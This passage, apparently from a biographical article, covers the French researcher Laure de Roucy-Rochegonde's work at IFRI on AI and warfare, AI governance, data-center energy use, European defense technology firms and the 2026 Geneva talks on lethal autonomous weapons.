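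She would reply that earlier weapons distanced the fighter's body from the killing, while AI also distances the fighter's awareness of it. This difference is real, but it may not be enough to show that AI changes the nature of war. If changing soldiers changes the nature of war, armed drones should already have done so, given the research she cites on their effects. Her case is stronger if the nature of war includes the commander's free judgment, as Clausewitz's trinity suggests. But most of her evidence concerns the people who approve targets, not the commanders and political leaders who decide what the war is for.

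Payne had already argued in an earlier book, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, that the nature of war would change. According to the bookseller Bookbot, he expected AI to cause this by altering the psychological basis of decisions about violence. De Roucy-Rochegonde's argument requires only that people stop questioning what machines recommend, even if people still make the decisions. Continuists would find it much harder to answer evidence that political leaders, and not just targeting officers, had stopped questioning those recommendations.

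## Directing the Center for Geopolitics of Technology, and public profile

De Roucy-Rochegonde has directed IFRI's Center for Geopolitics of Technology since February 2024. IFRI launched the center in the fall of 2020 to study, from a European standpoint, how critical technologies are changing relations between states, international organizations and companies. Its subjects include semiconductors, satellites and weapons.

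An older version of the center's web page, IFRI's *Center for Geopolitics of Technology*, listed four themes: power, sovereignty, governance and society. IFRI was still using them in the spring of 2025 but has since replaced them with six, which the current IFRI page describes:

- European technological sovereignty, meaning how far the European Union can act on its own in fields such as cloud computing, chips and raw materials
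- the technological rivalry between the United States and China
- emerging technological powers, such as India, the Gulf countries, Brazil and Kenya
- governance, including AI rules and competition over technical standards
- technologies with both civilian and military uses, and the companies that sell them
- space

Her earlier specialty falls mainly under the fifth theme, and partly under governance.

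IFRI's team list of September 2026 names her and two researchers at the center, Mathilde Velliet and Paul Wohrer. Velliet works on American and Chinese technology policy, including export controls, and Wohrer works on space. The Security Studies Center is larger, with six researchers and four seconded officers. Her center also has three associates: Hugo Le Picard, Benjamin Pajot and Julien Nocetti, whom it shares with IFRI's Russia/Eurasia Center.

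IFRI's annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026), lists 11 online publications by the center in 2025. Four were about space and none was mainly about weapons. Pajot examined the Chinese company DeepSeek and considered its AI more an optimization of existing technology than a revolution. Wohrer argued that Europe's space policy, built on science, cooperation and trade, now needed defense as a fourth pillar.

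Companies and other private organizations provide more than 70% of IFRI's resources, and the state pays a subsidy. At the end of 2025, the donors included Google, the arms manufacturers Thales, Safran and MBDA, and Helsing, which develops AI for armed forces. Some donors work in fields the center studies, but the donor list does not link any of them to a particular publication. Under IFRI's ethics charter, the board must rule on any funding whose size or origin could cast doubt on the institute's independence.

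### AI governance and the Paris summit

De Roucy-Rochegonde wrote about AI governance in a chapter for IFRI's yearbook, Ramses 2025. In IFRI's *L'Intelligence artificielle* (2024), she described many international forums trying to organize cooperation on rules for AI. She argued that such rules would make sense only if they were global, and that governments now had to go beyond general principles.

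On February 3, 2025, a week before France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, she returned to the subject in *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025). She wrote that the risks of unregulated AI made it urgent to harmonize national and international efforts, and that the summit could be an unprecedented opportunity to agree on a global framework for AI that served the public good. The study also outlined for decision-makers the gaps in regulation, the interests influencing agreements under negotiation, and the compromises that global rules would require. On February 5, she presented the subject to IFRI's donors in a half-hour briefing.

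The summit did not produce the framework she had hoped for. About 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a non-binding declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The declaration consisted largely of principles and was neither global nor specific enough to meet the standard in her yearbook chapter.

Her two requirements are also hard to meet together. Governments can easily sign general principles, but detailed obligations give the countries with the most advanced AI industries a reason to stay out. A framework might therefore have to be weak to include everyone, since a strict one could leave out the companies that matter most.

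RFI reported that week that President Emmanuel Macron had presented a 109-billion-euro plan for AI infrastructure in France, including computing clusters and data centers.

### Data centers and electricity

Two weeks after the summit, de Roucy-Rochegonde and Adrien Buffard published *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand* (2025), a joint project of her center and IFRI's Center for Energy and Climate. The paper compares AI's electricity use with that of the wider digital sector. IFRI's summary gives these estimates.

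| Use | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|
| Information and communication technologies | 9% |
| Data centers | 1 to 1.3% |
| AI | Less than 0.2% |

AI accounted for about 10% of data centers' electricity demand, or 0.10 to 0.13% of the world's electricity, which is consistent with the last row of the table. Data centers used only about an eighth of the sector's total. Cloud services had initially driven the growth in data center demand, and AI was now adding to it. The two authors expected AI's share of that demand to reach around 20% by 2030, and hyperscale centers, the very large sites that major cloud companies favor, to gain ground on smaller ones.

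If AI's share of data centers' electricity use doubled, its consumption would more than double, because the total is growing too. In April 2025, the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* that data centers had used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, slightly more than the IFRI range. It projected just under 3% by 2030. If AI accounted for 20% of that, it would use almost 0.6% of the world's electricity, about three times the ceiling that de Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard gave for early 2025.

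IFRI's 20% forecast may also prove too low. The IEA later projected that data centers' annual consumption would rise from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030, and attributed almost half of the increase to accelerated servers, which mostly run AI. The increase from these servers alone would equal about a quarter of data centers' demand in 2030, before counting the electricity that AI already used in 2024. The comparison is approximate because accelerated servers also do other work and their figures exclude cooling. Even so, the IEA projection supports the direction of IFRI's forecast and suggests faster growth.

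### European DefTech

On February 16, 2026, de Roucy-Rochegonde and Alexandre Papaemmanuel published *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech*. DefTech refers to young technology companies, often built around software, that sell to armed forces but come from outside the traditional arms industry. The paper starts with American ambition. In November 2023, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the drone and software maker Anduril, predicted that the role of the United States in future conflicts would be "not to be the world police, but to be the world gun store". He cited Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system, as an example.

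Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde interpreted Luckey's remark as a plan to profit from global rearmament and use better technology to dominate the arms market, at least in the West. In response, according to the subtitle, they proposed rethinking Europe's whole system of defense innovation. The remark is good evidence of what one founder wants, but not of how much of the market such companies have won.

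On October 2, 2025, her center and IFRI's defense research unit held a seminar on how to integrate newcomers into military AI. The speakers came from Thales and Safran AI, both part of established arms groups, and from Helsing, a newcomer. Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the French defense ministry's AI agency, also took part, along with a defense economist and a law professor.

The topic relates to her 2022 concern about European dependence on foreign arms suppliers. Strong European DefTech companies would reduce that dependence, but they would not remove the risk of a supplier's veto, which she raised in September 2026. A French or German software company could also refuse its government's terms, although the government would have more legal power over it than over an American company.

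IFRI has scheduled an invitation-only debate on the technology industry's military turn and Europe's strategic autonomy for December 10, 2026.

### Interviews, essays and debates

IFRI appears often in the French media. It counted more than 7,950 citations and appearances worldwide in 2025, including more than 205 from the radio station France Culture. These totals cover the whole institute, so Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde's own profile is easier to judge from individual examples.

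Some of her interviews concern the center's newer subjects. During the week of Macron's investment announcement, RFI interviewed her about the international significance of Mistral AI, the French company that had just launched its assistant Le Chat. RFI presented the launch as a sign that European companies could challenge Silicon Valley.

Her writing for a wider readership has mostly been about war. The weekly *Le 1 hebdo* published her article "La guerre automatisée" ("Automated war") on February 5, 2025. She also contributed chapters to two collections that year. In *IA : Enjeux et responsabilités*, from CNRS Éditions, she wrote about war without democratic consent and how to keep political control of force when weapons are autonomous. In *Jamais sans mon ennemi ?*, from Gallimard, she asked whether a robot is an adversary like any other. Both chapters address questions close to those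 in her 2024 book.

Fabrice Weissman of MSF's research team prepared and moderated the October 14, 2025 debate with Ferey and de Roucy-Rochegonde. In its introduction, the team wrote that armed forces had long presented AI and drones as a way to limit casualties, but that Gaza and Ukraine showed a more disturbing reality. Its examples included surveillance systems that gave each Palestinian a "risk score". It asked how these technologies changed the violence suffered by civilians and those who come to their aid, and what ethical and legal limits still applied. The team's view that these technologies push humans to the margins of decisions on force resembles the two speakers' conclusion about Lavender in 2024.

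In 2025, IFRI researchers took part in more than 20 hearings at the Assemblée nationale, the French Senate and the German Bundestag. One dealt with digital interference and AI, a subject close to the work of de Roucy-Rochegonde's center. IFRI lists the hearings by topic and does not say who testified, so it is unclear whether she took part.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

De Roucy-Rochegonde had followed the CCW talks since her doctorate. In November 2026, the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva for their seventh review conference, planned for November 16 to 20, to decide whether to open negotiations on an agreement about LAWS. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting the negotiations.

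IFRI followed the talks closely. Its editorial *« Robots tueurs »* (2026) assessed the balance of power before the conference, the possible outcomes and France's room for maneuver. On November 2, an IFRI guest discussed autonomous weapons on France Culture's program *Cultures monde*, in an episode the institute lists as *Armes autonomes, un sursaut contre les "robots tueurs"?* (2026). Neither the editorial nor the broadcast can be attributed to de Roucy-Rochegonde with confidence, so they are evidence of the institute's interest rather than her views.

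Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators spent the last night arguing over a few words.

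The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday, November 21. The states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but made no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the meeting, called this a significant achievement in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also called it a significant achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots criticized a "watered-down mandate", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that the delay put civilians at risk.

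The result still allows for the nonbinding declaration de Roucy-Rochegonde preferred in 2022, and it supports her warning that some of France's adversaries would not accept limits. But she had expected a declaration to be easier to reach, and in Geneva even a promise to negotiate took all night. Meanwhile, the weapons are advancing, and activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale.

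The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block an agreement. Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. Governments did this to ban antipersonnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined those treaties. A similar treaty on LAWS could bind the 100 or so countries that want one, and might make the weapons less acceptable everywhere. It would fall short of the global regulation that de Roucy-Rochegonde called for in her yearbook chapter, since the states most likely to build the weapons would probably not join.
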